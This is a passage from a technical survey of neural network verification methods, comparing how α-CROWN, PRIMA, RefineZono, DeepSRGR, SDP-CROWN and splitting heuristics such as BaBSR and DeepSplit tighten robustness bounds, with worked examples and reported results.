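| Optimised slopes, one split at a time | 94 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Optimised slopes, many splits in parallel | 12 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

The second and fourth rows differ only in whether the slopes are optimised. Optimisation made verification about 50 times faster on the easy properties and 37 times faster on the deep network, and the real difference is probably larger because of the time limit. The first and last rows are less useful for judging tightness. On the easy properties, the full method went through 2,589 subproblems on average and BaBSR only 585, so the full method's advantage came from bounds that took less time to compute.

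α-CROWN also loses something that a linear program keeps. Xu and colleagues give the example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), computed with two separate neurons. If branch and bound makes one copy active and the other inactive, no input other than x = 0 fits both conditions, but α-CROWN still allows every x in [−1, 1] and returns −1. Their verifier therefore falls back on linear programs when 12,000 subproblems remain open.

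### Joint constraints on groups of neurons

No choice of slopes restores correlation between neurons. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier verifier, kPoly, which takes small groups of k neurons from a layer and computes the convex hull of each group's joint inputs and outputs. kPoly then imposes the constraints from all the groups at once.

Grouping neurons helps only if the verifier keeps some relation between the group's inputs in addition to their separate bounds. An example is the query x₂₁ + x₂₂ ≤ 2, for which DeepPoly's bound is 3. If the only constraints on x₁₁ and x₁₂ are that each lies in [−2, 2], the joint hull is the product of the two neurons' triangles, which adds no new constraint.

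PRIMA, Müller and colleagues' own verifier, bounds every sum in which each pre-activation has coefficient −1, 0 or 1. That gives 3^k − 1 constraints for a group of k neurons, or eight for a pair. In this example, the eight constraints exactly describe the diamond |x₁₁| + |x₁₂| ≤ 2, which is the set of pre-activation values the network can reach. PRIMA then cuts the diamond along the lines where a pre-activation is zero. In each of the four pieces the ReLUs are linear, and their outputs sum to x₁₁ + x₁₂, x₁₁, x₁₂ or 0, depending on the piece. None of these exceeds 2 on the diamond, so x₂₁ + x₂₂ ≤ 2 holds on every piece and therefore on the convex hull of all four.

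The main obstacle is the number of possible groups of neurons. A layer of 100 neurons has 161,700 groups of three, and each requires computing a convex hull in six dimensions. PRIMA uses groups of three to five neurons, limits how much they overlap and approximates the hulls, which lets it handle up to 100 times as many groups as earlier methods.

Müller and colleagues report that PRIMA verified up to 14% more images than existing methods on ReLU networks. Those methods included kPoly, which also uses joint constraints, so the figure mostly measures the benefit of constraining more groups of neurons rather than the benefit of joint constraints themselves. A comparison with DeepPoly, such as the one in Afzal's benchmarks, does not isolate the effect of joint constraints either, because PRIMA and kPoly pass their constraints to a linear-programming solver, which also removes DeepPoly's restriction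 to one lower line per neuron. Ma and colleagues have since developed other hull methods, but Kern and colleagues note that these do not support slope optimisation.

Semidefinite relaxations offer a cleaner test, because adding one kind of joint constraint makes a large difference. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) describes each neuron by its output p = y and the difference q = y − z. The neuron computes a ReLU exactly when p and q are both non-negative and pq = 0. The relaxation replaces every product of two such quantities, including those from different neurons, with an entry of a matrix. The standard version requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, as a matrix of real products always is, but this still allows some negative entries. The tighter version also requires every entry to be non-negative, because each entry stands for a product of two non-negative numbers.

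Zhang and colleagues compared the standard formulation and the tighter one with the exact optimum on small random networks with two inputs, using 100 networks of each size. The standard bounds became looser as the networks grew wider or deeper, while the tighter relaxation was exact in all but two cases. The two formulations differ in the non-negativity condition and in some other constraints, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of that condition. Zhang and colleagues cite an ablation by Brown and colleagues that removed only the non-negativity condition and produced relative errors of 100 to 10,000.

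Their illustration uses ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the two neurons from the query above, and the tighter relaxation allows a strictly smaller set of outputs. It is not known whether this relaxation stays nearly exact on larger, trained networks. The matrix has an entry for every pair of quantities, and a standard solver ran out of memory on a network with eleven hidden layers of eleven neurons.

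### Tighter pre-activation bounds

*Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduces RefineZono, which tightens the intervals [l, u]. RefineZono runs the zonotope analysis DeepZ, but before each ReLU layer after the first, it encodes the network up to that point as a mixed-integer program and minimises and maximises individual pre-activations. If the solver runs out of time, it returns the best bound it has proved so far, which is still sound. In deeper layers, where the integer programs become too slow, RefineZono uses linear programs with triangle relaxations instead.

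The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that each verifier proved robust. The first six networks classify MNIST digits, and the last one classifies CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Network | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono | RefineZono, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 100 | 0.02 | 31 | 47 | 67 | 194 |
| 9 × 100 | 0.02 | 28 | 44 | 59 | 246 |
| 6 × 200 | 0.015 | 13 | 32 | 39 | 567 |
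| 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 12 | 30 | 38 | 826 |
| Small convolutional | 0.12 | 7 | 13 | 21 | 748 |
| Large convolutional, trained for robustness | 0.2 | 79 | 78 | 80 | 193 |
| 6 × 100, CIFAR-10 | 0.0012 | 31 | 46 | 46 | 765 |

RefineZono builds on DeepZ, so DeepZ is the proper control. Tightening the pre-activation bounds raised the result by 26 to 36 percentage points on the first four networks, but by only one point on the network trained for robustness. DeepPoly used different lines and back-substitution to gain 16 to 19 points over DeepZ on the same four networks, without calling a solver. On the CIFAR-10 network, both repairs reached 46%.

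In another experiment, which changed less at a time, they ran an exact mixed-integer verifier on a small MNIST network with pre-activation bounds from three sources. These bounds appear as constants in the exact encoding, so looser ones leave the solver more work. All three versions proved 85% of the images robust. The average time was 123 seconds with interval bounds, 35 with bounds from linear programs and 28 with zonotopes. The bounds from linear programs were tighter than those from zonotopes but took longer to compute.

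Tightening a neuron's interval also changes the lines at that neuron, because they depend on l and u. In Singh and colleagues' worked example, an unstable neuron has the interval [−1.5, 1], and the integer program raises the lower end to −1. The largest gap falls from 0.6 to 0.5, but the slope of the zonotope's lines rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

Let p be the output of that layer's other neuron, which is always active, and q the output of the unstable one. The example's weights make the margin p + 2q + 0.25. The unrefined zonotope gives a lower bound of −0.45. With the refined lines, the zonotope by itself gives a worse bound, −0.75, because it still contains the pre-activation −1.5, where the steeper lower line is further from the true output. RefineZono avoids this by storing the refined intervals next to the zonotope. These intervals give p ≥ 1 and q ≥ −0.5, so the margin is at least 0.25.

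Later tools combine these repairs. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), α,β-CROWN tightened the bounds of as many hidden neurons as it could with mixed-integer programs and the rest with α-CROWN. Its developers did not use linear programs here, because α-CROWN's bounds can be tighter.

### DeepSRGR and the negated property

RefineZono computes pre-activation bounds that hold for every input in the region, but proving a property only requires considering the inputs that might violate it. DeepSRGR, introduced in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), uses this fact to get narrower bounds.

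1. Run DeepPoly. For each rival class whose margin DeepPoly cannot prove positive, collect DeepPoly's linear constraints and add the negated property, margin ≤ 0. If the network is robust, no real input satisfies these conditions, and Yang and colleagues call the set they describe a spurious region.
2. Use a linear program to check whether the region is empty. If it is, the network never prefers this rival, and the method moves on to the next one.
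3. Otherwise, minimise and maximise every input variable and every unstable pre-activation over the region.
4. If a neuron's new lower bound is at least 0, treat the neuron as active. If its new upper bound is at most 0, treat it as inactive.
5. Run DeepPoly again on the smaller input box, with the new bounds imposed. If the margin is now positive everywhere, the assumption that it was not has led to a contradiction, which rules out the rival. Otherwise, return to step 2, for at most five rounds in the main experiments.

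After the method rules out a rival, it adds the constraint that this rival's margin is non-negative when it checks the remaining rivals.

Yang and colleagues' example has two inputs in [−1, 1] and the outputs y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5). The property is y₂ > y₁. The second ReLU is always active. The first has pre-activation bounds [−2, 2] and upper line ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1, so

y₂ − y₁ ≥ (x₁ + x₂ + 2.5) − ½(x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5 ≥ −0.5,

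and the proof fails. DeepSRGR now assumes y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0. By the bound just derived, this requires x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ −3, which leaves a small triangle of inputs with corners (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (−1, −⅔). On this triangle, x₁ − x₂ lies in [−⅓, 1]. The upper line for the narrower interval is 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.25, and the second run of DeepPoly gives

y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 2.25 ≥ 0.25.

Any input that violated the property would have a margin of at least 0.25, so no such input exists. The improvement comes from the new line at the unstable neuron. The smaller input box does not directly improve the bound here, since the old upper line still gives −0.5 on it.

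For their main test, Yang and colleagues chose difficult perturbation sizes and 50 images for each of four fully connected MNIST networks.

| Network | ε | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved by DeepSRGR | DeepSRGR, average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 0.037 | 14 | 35 | 781 |
| 6 × 100 | 0.026 | 19 | 31 | 1,689 |
| 6 × 200 | 0.021 | 14 | 25 | 6,178 |
| 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 25 | 36 | 8,960 |

Most of that time was spent solving linear programs. Each round requires 1,928 linear programs when there are 784 pixels and 180 unstable neurons. In a separate test on three images per network, DeepSRGR increased the largest provable perturbation by more than a third on a network with six layers of 20 neurons, but by only about a tenth on the 9 × 200 network.

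Raising the limit from 5 rounds to 20 proved only two of the 15 properties that remained unproved on the 3 × 100 network, and raising it to 50 proved no more. These longer runs ruled out 13 more spurious regions and left another 13 open. DeepSRGR had settled the states of an average of 103 neurons in the regions it ruled out, but only 9 in the others.

The gain over DeepPoly is hard to attribute to a single cause. The linear programs in all of these experiments used triangle relaxations, so they also removed the error from DeepPoly's choice of a single lower line. Yang and colleagues did not run the programs without the negated property, so the experiments don't show how much that assumption adds.

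The lines can also change between rounds. DeepPoly uses a lower line with slope 1 on [−2, 3], but switches to slope 0 if the interval shrinks to [−2, 1]. At z = 1, the new relaxation allows an output of 0, which the old one ruled out. Because of such switches, Yang and colleagues can't guarantee that every round is at least as tight as the one before.

### The shape of the set

Chiu and colleagues, whose input regions are Euclidean balls, distinguish geometric loss, which comes from an enclosing set that is too large, from functional loss, which comes from linear bounds weaker than the set allows. Changing the set and the bounds separately can show how much each kind of loss reduces precision.

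Suppose the 784 pre-activations of a layer can take any values in a ball of radius 1 around zero. Bounding each one separately gives the interval [−1, 1], and the corners of the resulting box are √784 = 28 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. The sum of the ReLU outputs is at most 28 on the ball, when every pre-activation is 1/28, but it reaches 784 at the corner of the box where every pre-activation is 1.

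α-CROWN uses the upper line ½z + ½ for each neuron. The constants add up to 392, and the sum of the ½z terms is at most 14 on the ball, so the bound is 406 instead of 28. No better line exists for the box, since these lines give exactly 784 at its worst corner. Chiu and colleagues show that, with the best slopes, α-CROWN always matches the true optimum over the box at a layer. It therefore has no functional loss in this sense, and the whole excess is geometric.

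SDP-CROWN (Chiu et al., 2025) requires the linear bound to hold only where the box overlaps a ball or an axis-aligned ellipsoid. It keeps α-CROWN's slopes and lowers the constant. In the example, ReLU(z) exceeds ½z by ½|z|. These excesses add up to at most 14 on the ball, so the constant drops from 392 to 14 and the bound becomes 28, which is exact.

Moving the ball's centre to a point where every pre-activation is −½ introduces functional loss. Each neuron then ranges over [−1.5, 0.5], and the upper line has slope ¼. The outputs can sum to at most ½, because raising one neuron to its maximum uses up the whole radius.

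| Method | Set | Slope | Upper bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | box | ¼ | 203 |
| SDP-CROWN | box and ball | ¼ | 14 at best |
| Free choice of slope | box and ball | 0 | 0.5 |

With slope ¼, the constant has to be large enough for the bound to hold at inputs where all the pre-activations are low, which makes the bound too high elsewhere on the ball. The constant bound ½ (slope 0) is valid and exact. The upper line through the endpoints is always the best one on an interval, but not always on a ball.

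The weights cause a further geometric loss. An affine layer turns a ball into an ellipsoid that is usually tilted, and SDP-CROWN encloses it in a second ellipsoid aligned with the axes. This second ellipsoid can be far too wide in the directions where the tilted one is narrow. Chiu and colleagues avoid this in affine-image SDP-CROWN by describing the set as the image of the previous layer's ellipsoid under the weights. They also let the slopes vary freely. An exact treatment would need a large semidefinite constraint at every step, so they replace that constraint with a stricter condition on the sums of the matrix's rows, which takes less computation to check and has adjustable weights.

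The method was tested on five convolutional networks trained without a limit on their Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the output can change with the input. The table gives verified accuracy, also called certified accuracy, in percent.

| Network and Euclidean radius | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Best earlier verifier | Affine-image SDP-CROWN | Gain over best earlier, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
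| MNIST, normal training, 0.15 | 3 | 42 | 42 | 69 | 27 |
| MNIST, trained on attacks, 0.25 | 0 | 33 | 33 | 90.5 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-10, normal training, 8/255 | 5 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 0.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 39.5 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 23 |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 17% to 57.5%, meaning percentage points. In relative terms, the second network's result rose by 174%. Two of the earlier verifiers use branch and bound with a limit of 150 seconds per image, while affine-image SDP-CROWN averaged 4 to 25 seconds without splitting. Adding branch and bound to it raised the gains to between 27 and 63.5 points.

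The step from α-CROWN to SDP-CROWN changes only the set, and it added 8.5 to 39 points. The next step changes both the set and the slopes. Chiu and colleagues separate these two changes in a test on average margins. Freeing the slopes of the original SDP-CROWN tightened the bounds, adding the affine image tightened them further, and optimising the weights in the row condition gave the best result. They made the changes only in this order, so the test doesn't show how much free slopes would add if the affine image came first.

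On nine other networks, trained to have small Lipschitz constants, both versions of SDP-CROWN enclosed the pre-activations in the same ball and did not use the affine image. The gain of 2 to 11.5 points on these networks should therefore come mainly from the free slopes. Gains were larger on the other five networks, which suggests that geometric loss matters much more when the weights stretch the set unevenly. This applies to Euclidean perturbations, where the input region is a ball. When the input region is itself a box, the analysis loses no precision at the input from replacing a ball with a box.

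### Repairs that overlap

These experiments show that one kind of precision loss was enough to block many proofs on particular networks. They do not measure how much each source contributes to the total error, because any of several repairs can fix the same failed proof.

In the four-ReLU network, the pre-activation bounds were exact and the error came from one lower line. Optimising the slopes removes the error, as does a linear program with triangle relaxations. DeepSRGR's bound tightening also removes it, even without triangles. If x₄₂ ≤ 0 is assumed, the constraint x₄₂ ≥ x₃₂ implies x₃₂ ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive, x₄₂ is 0 and the margin cannot be negative. A verifier's success after tightening bounds therefore does not show that the original bounds were loose.

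Counting proved properties can also mislead, because a property counts only when its bound rises above zero. Suppose the true margin is 1 and two sources of error each lower the bound by 0.8, so the bound is −0.6. Removing either source raises it to 0.2, so each source would seem responsible for the whole failure when tested alone. If each source instead lowers the bound by 1.2, removing only one leaves it at −0.2. Neither experiment would then increase the number of proved properties, although removing both sources would complete the proof.

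The repairs also act on too many neurons at once to identify the ones responsible. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of all unstable neurons together. In one spurious region of a network with six layers of 500 neurons, DeepSRGR settled the state of 1,269 of the 1,371 unstable neurons, though the proof may have needed only a few of them. Chiu and colleagues come closer to locating the error because they imposed the affine image only on the first layer, but they also freed the slopes in the same comparison.

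Only Singh and colleagues varied which neurons received the most solver time. Their verifier, RefineZono, ranks the neurons in a layer by the width of their intervals and the size of their outgoing weights, and gives the solver more time for those at the top. When they reversed the ranking on the 9 × 200 network and kept everything else the same, RefineZono verified two fewer images and its running time barely changed. This is a weak test of the ranking, because the reversed version still refined neurons throughout the layer and changed only how long the solver worked on each.

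## Scores computed from weights and bounds

A verifier that splits neurons has to pick one at a time, often from thousands of unstable ones, and pick again for every subproblem it fails to prove. The fastest way to pick is to score each neuron with a formula, using numbers already computed when bounding the subproblem, such as the neuron's interval [l, u] and output coefficient A. The verifier then splits the neuron with the highest score, without solving another problem or examining a counterexample.

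### Width, gap and sensitivity

The simplest score is the width of the interval, u − l. Verifiers that split the input box often halve the widest coordinate. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural controllers, describes this rule and a refinement that weights each coordinate by its influence on the current bound. For a ReLU, width alone is misleading. A neuron with interval [−0.1, 10] has a width of 10.1, but its upper line is at most 0.1 above the true output. A neuron with interval [−2, 2] has a width of only 4, but its upper line is up to 1 above the true output.

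The largest gap, −lu/(u − l), is therefore a better score. The verifier Marabou can use a related score, polarity, which depends only on the ratio of the two bounds. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define polarity as the larger of u/l and l/u, and use it to find the neurons whose state is most undecided. As printed, the formula gives −1 for [−2, 2] and −0.01 for [−0.1, 10], so picking the highest scores would select the most lopsided intervals, the opposite of the stated aim. Polarity also ignores scale, so [−0.001, 0.001] and [−2, 2] get the same score even though the largest gap is 2,000 times as large for the second interval.

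The gap and the polarity describe a neuron in isolation. In the four-ReLU network, x₄₁ has a maximum gap of 1 but cancels out of the margin, so splitting it achieves nothing. A score meant to predict the effect of a split has to include the neuron's influence on the output.

Neurify, the verifier introduced in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, ranks unstable neurons only by their influence on the network's output. It computes the gradient of the output with respect to each unstable neuron's pre-activation and splits the neuron with the largest gradient. A linear-programming solver then checks the two halves. The reasoning is that an error matters more at a neuron with a larger effect on the output.

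This rule does not account for the size of each neuron's error. Suppose one neuron has the interval [−0.01, 0.01] and a gradient of 10, and another has [−5, 5] and a gradient of 1. Neurify splits the first neuron, although its error can change the output by only about 0.05, compared with 2.5 for the second.

The Neurify paper reports that splitting helps, but it does not compare the gradient rule with another rule. On a convolutional MNIST network, splitting reduced the number of undecided images from 58 to 12 out of 100 at one perturbation size and from 100 to 90 at the next larger size. Splitting randomly chosen neurons might have produced part of the same gain.

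Multiplying the gap by the sensitivity removes both faults. The product is large only if a neuron introduces a sizeable error and later layers pass it on.

### Error terms in a zonotope

A zonotope analysis computes this product as a by-product of its normal work. For an unstable ReLU it uses two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l), which are −lu/(u − l) apart at every pre-activation z. The output therefore lies within half that distance of the line midway between them:

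y = λz + μ + μe, where μ = −lu/(2(u − l)).

Here e is a new noise symbol that belongs only to this neuron. In an example from *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025), a neuron with pre-activation bounds [−1, 1] gets y = ½z + ¼ + ¼e.

The symbol then passes through the later layers. An affine layer multiplies its coefficient by weights and adds up the results from different paths. An unstable ReLU multiplies the coefficient by its own λ, an active one leaves it unchanged, and an inactive one sets it to zero. The output is a centre plus a sum of terms, each a symbol times its coefficient c. Each term moves the output by at most |c| in either direction, so the output's width is twice the sum of the |c|. The neuron's direct share of that width is its own |c| divided by the sum.

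Since μ is half the largest gap, |c| equals ½|A| times the largest gap. This is the product from the accounting identity for back-substitution, but here it does not depend on the input because the lines are parallel.

The four-ReLU network shows how the scores differ. Let e₁ and e₂ stand for the two inputs, and let e₂₁, e₂₂ and e₄₂ be the symbols of the neurons x₂₁, x₂₂ and x₄₂. The first ReLU layer gives

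x₂₁ = ½e₁ − ½e₂ + ½ + ½e₂₁,

x₂₂ = ½e₁ + ½e₂ + ½ + ½e₂₂.

Substituting these into x₃₂ = −0.5x₂₁ + x₂₂ gives

x₃₂ = ¼ + ¼e₁ + ¾e₂ − ¼e₂₁ + ½e₂₂,

which ranges over [−1.5, 2]. At x₄₂ the slope is therefore 4/7 and μ is 3/7. The margin, 2x₄₂, becomes

8/7 + (2/7)e₁ + (6/7)e₂ − (2/7)e₂₁ + (4/7)e₂₂ + (6/7)e₄₂.

The absolute coefficients add up to 20/7, so the margin ranges over [−12/7, 4]. The inputs account for 40% of the width and the neurons for the other 60%.

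| Neuron | Interval width | Largest gap | Coefficient size, abs(A) | Error coefficient, abs(c) | Share of the margin's width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂₁ | 4 | 1 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 10% |
| x₂₂ | 4 | 1 | 8/7 | 4/7 | 20% |
| x₄₁ | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| x₄₂ | 3.5 | 6/7 | 2 | 6/7 | 30% |

Width and gap both rank x₄₂ last and give the irrelevant x₄₁ the same score as the first-layer neurons. The share of the width ranks x₄₂ first, and splitting x₄₂ proves the property.

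That success is partly accidental. The combined term μ + μe is never negative, so it can only raise x₄₂ above its lower line. Because x₄₂ has a positive coefficient in the margin, the error term at x₄₂ adds 12/7 to the margin's upper bound and nothing to its lower bound. The proof depends only on the lower bound, which is too low because the lower line, (4/7)x₃₂, is negative when x₃₂ is.

A neuron's share of the width includes errors in both directions, but a proof depends only on the lower bound of the margin. If the score includes only the error terms that lower the margin, only x₂₁ remains. It has a negative coefficient in the margin, and its error lowers the margin by up to 4/7.

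### BaBSR's estimate of the improvement

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced BaBSR, which Xu and colleagues later used as the baseline for α-CROWN. BaBSR estimates how much a split would raise the lower bound on the margin. It starts from a closed formula for that bound, which amounts to back-substitution with lower and upper lines of the same slope λ.

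Suppose a neuron has bias b and output coefficient A. It affects the bound in three places:

- Its bias contributes λAb.
- If A is negative, back-substitution uses the upper line, whose constant lowers the bound by |A| times the largest gap.
- Its slope affects the coefficients of all earlier neurons and of the inputs.

After a split, the slope is 1 in the active case and 0 in the inactive case, and the constant disappears from both. The bias contribution changes by (1 − λ)Ab in the active case and by −λAb in the inactive case. BaBSR takes the worse of these two changes, adds the gain from removing the constant, and ignores the effect on earlier layers. In the notation used here, the score is

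s = | min((1 − λ)Ab, −λAb) + max(−A, 0) · (−lu/(u − l)) |.

Including the earlier layers would take up to two backward passes through the network for every candidate neuron. Without them, a single pass scores all the neurons. Bunel and colleagues justify leaving them out by observing, on several datasets, that the two remaining terms usually dominate when the weights in each layer are of similar size.

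The last part of the formula is gap times sensitivity, but BaBSR counts it only for neurons whose upper line the bound uses. The bias part is never positive, because its two candidates have opposite signs. When A is positive, the score is therefore the absolute value of an estimated decrease, and a neuron can rank high because the formula predicts that splitting it makes the bias term worse.

When all the biases are zero, a neuron with positive A always scores zero, as x₄₂ does in the four-ReLU network. BaBSR's own bounding method gives x₃₂ the interval [−1, 2], so λ is ⅔ at x₄₂ and the output coefficient of x₂₁ is −⅔. The scores are ⅔ for x₂₁ and 0 for the other three neurons. Ranking x₂₁ first would be harmless in Bunel and colleagues' verifier, which bounds each subproblem with a linear program that contains the triangle relaxation, because that program already proves the property. A verifier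 that keeps a single lower line at x₄₂ would split x₂₁ first, which is the wrong neuron.

Bunel and colleagues also added rules for cases where they found the scores unreliable. Splitting neurons in the sparsest convolutional layer, where each neuron depends on few inputs, often barely improved the bound, so BaBSR chooses from that layer only when scores in the other layers are relatively small. When all scores are close to zero, it picks a neuron at random, favoring the other layers.

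Their experiments support the score for large networks and early splits. They compared BaBSR with a mixed-integer solver on robustness properties of a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and a smaller version with 1,226. BaBSR did much better throughout on the larger network. On the smaller one, it was well ahead on easy properties but slightly behind on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that the estimates become unreliable after many splits. BaBSR may never have reached that stage on the larger network, where each linear program takes longer and it made at most a tenth as many splits before the time limit.

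Neurify solved none of the easy properties within 100 seconds. That comparison doesn't show which score is better, because the two verifiers also compute bounds differently.

BaBSR did badly on 81 small networks that Bunel and colleagues built so that neurons in the same layer were highly correlated. Its formula treats every other neuron's bounds as fixed, which is wrong when one split determines several neurons. Suppose a layer contains ten identical neurons with interval [−1, 1], no bias and output coefficient −0.1 each. The largest gap is ½, so each scores 0.05. Splitting any one of them fixes the state of all ten, and a verifier that updates their bounds gains 0.5. BaBSR would still split an unrelated neuron with a score of 0.1 first. A variant that recomputed the bounds of one layer with linear programs after each split did better on these networks.

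### Effects on later neurons

*DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) distinguishes three effects of splitting a neuron. The direct effect is that the neuron's own error term disappears. The indirect effect is that later neurons get tighter pre-activation bounds, which shrinks their error terms. The propagation effect is that earlier terms pass through the correct linear piece of the ReLU instead of its lower line. DeepSplit's score estimates only the direct and indirect effects.

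DeepSplit stores each quantity as a linear expression in the inputs plus a list of errors. At an unstable ReLU, it uses the lower line λz and adds an error between 0 and the largest gap. Later weights scale this error and can make it negative. A positive error raises the upper bound of a later quantity, and a negative one reduces its lower bound. If the property requires a positive margin, a neuron's direct score is the size of its error at the margin when that error is negative, and 0 otherwise. When there are several margins, DeepSplit sums their coefficients and computes one score from the sum.

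For the indirect effect, consider a neuron h and a later unstable neuron v. The error at v vanishes if v's lower bound rises to 0 or its upper bound falls to 0. DeepSplit estimates how far splitting h goes towards this:

r(h, v) = |error of h at v| / |l|, if that error is negative,

r(h, v) = |error of h at v| / u, if it is positive,

where l and u are v's pre-activation bounds. The full score is

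s(h) = direct score of h + sum over later neurons v of r(h, v) · s(v).

Neurons in the last hidden layer have only a direct score, so DeepSplit starts there and works backwards.

For example, let v have the interval [−1, 3] and enter the margin with coefficient −2. Its largest gap is 0.75, so its direct score is 1.5. Suppose an earlier neuron h has a direct score of only 0.1 but lowers v's lower bound by 0.4. Then r(h, v) is 0.4, and v adds 0.4 · 1.5 = 0.6 to h's score. If h affects ten neurons like v in the same layer, its score is 0.1 + 10 · 0.6 = 6.1, and it ranks above all ten.

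These fractions are rough estimates. Raising v's lower bound from −1 to −0.6 reduces the largest gap from 0.75 to 0.5, a reduction of one third, but the formula gives 0.4. The formula also has no upper limit. If h lowers v's lower bound by 2 and that bound is −1, the estimated fraction is 2, although a split can't remove more than all of v's error.

Henriksen and Lomuscio tested the indirect term by switching off only that term, using an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. They also switched off two other parts of the verifier in turn.

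| Version | Properties solved | Time in seconds | Average number of branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75 | 31.6 | 8,643 |
| Direct score only | 75 | 429.9 | 174,040 |
| Weaker encoding of split conditions | 75 | 184.7 | 82,966 |
| No back-substitution | 72 | 5,568.3 | 1,470,569 |

With the direct score alone, the verifier explored 20 times as many branches and took 13.6 times as long. This is strong evidence that the effect on later neurons matters, at least on this network. Because the network has only two hidden layers, that effect can only come from the first layer acting on the second. Removing back-substitution worsened performance far more, so back-substitution mattered more to the verifier than the choice of neuron.

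The propagation effect can also determine whether a proof succeeds. In the four-ReLU network, DeepSplit's score is 4/7 for x₂₁ and 0 for every other neuron, so the indirect term adds nothing. If the verifier splits x₂₁ and keeps the zonotope's lines elsewhere, the lower bound on the margin rises from −12/7 to −4/3 in both cases, still too low for a proof. Splitting x₄₂ completes the proof by replacing its lower line with the correct linear piece, so all of that gain comes from the propagation effect. Henriksen and Lomuscio say they left the effect out because it had no significant impact on ReLU networks in their tests, but they give no figures.

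### Six scores on the same networks

The fairest way to compare scores is to change only the score. Ladner and Althoff (2023) did this in *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis*, on networks with sigmoid activations, which are smooth S-shaped functions. Their verifier replaces each activation function with a polynomial plus an error d. It refines a neuron by raising the order of this polynomial, not by splitting the neuron, and the higher order usually makes d smaller. It represents the resulting curved sets as polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of the noise symbols.

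The experiment used ten networks with random weights for each of seven depths. Each network had two inputs, two outputs and 50 neurons in each intermediate layer, and all had the same input box, [−1, 1]². The verifier started from order 1 everywhere and refined for up to 15 rounds, stopping earlier if the sets became too large to handle. Precision was measured as the area of the final output set divided by its area before refinement, so a smaller value means a tighter analysis.

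The sensitivity s of a neuron was the combined size of the derivatives of both outputs with respect to the neuron's input, at a random point in the box. The table shows on how many of the ten networks each score gave the smallest area. Linear and activation layers count separately, so a 16-layer network has eight sigmoid layers.

| Score | 4 layers | 6 layers | 8 layers | 10 layers | 12 layers | 14 layers | 16 layers |
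|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error times sensitivity, d · s | 1 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Error d | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Error divided by layer number | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All neurons equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On networks with six or more layers, error times sensitivity gave the tightest result in 52 of 60 cases, and error alone did in the other eight. At four layers, error times sensitivity gave the tightest result only once. The counts in the four-layer column add up to 16, so several scores tied, and choosing neurons at random did as well as choosing them by error. With only two layers of sigmoids, the choice of neuron apparently made little difference.

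The counts do not measure the size of the advantage. Ladner and Althoff also plotted the average area over time for the 14-layer networks. All the scores that included the error worked well on these networks, and the product reached the smallest area. The error alone mostly selected neurons in early layers. The product spread the refinements more evenly, because a small error in a late layer can affect the output more than a large one in an early layer. It also allowed more rounds of refinement before the sets became too large.

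Sensitivity alone never performed best, probably because a neuron remains sensitive after refinement has made its error small, so the score can keep selecting it when further refinement would help little. Ladner and Althoff prove that their enclosure converges to the true output set, given unlimited rounds and computing power, but the proof requires a score proportional to the error.

### Whole layers or single neurons

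Ladner and Althoff also compared two ways of using the scores. The neuron-wise version refines the highest-scoring neuron and every neuron in the same layer with at least a tenth of its score. The layer-wise version refines every neuron in the layer with the highest combined score. Layer-wise refinement usually gave better results, and they saw no benefit in selecting individual neurons.

Not every neuron in the layer was necessarily responsible. On a small network with two hidden layers of five neurons, the neuron-wise version left one first-layer neuron unrefined, yet its final output set was about as tight as the layer-wise version's. However, it took ten rounds, while the layer-wise version took six.

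Refining the extra neurons adds little computation in this method. The number of terms in the set after a layer depends on the highest polynomial order in that layer, so raising the other neurons to the same order adds no terms, although evaluating their polynomials takes some time. In a test on a neural controller for a quadrotor, the analysis with every polynomial at order 1 could not prove that the aircraft stabilises within five seconds. Refining the first activation layer once was enough for the proof, but the test didn't show how many neurons in that layer had to be refined.

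Splitting every neuron in a layer with 50 unstable ReLUs creates up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion, so there is a strong reason to find the few neurons that matter. A verifier can still use layers to decide which neurons to split first. In 2022, Yin, Chen and colleagues proposed one that splits layer by layer until the states of the hidden neurons are known, and uses the resulting conditions to shrink the input set before each new analysis. According to Koller and colleagues, it picks the largest unstable neuron in the first layer that still has undecided neurons.

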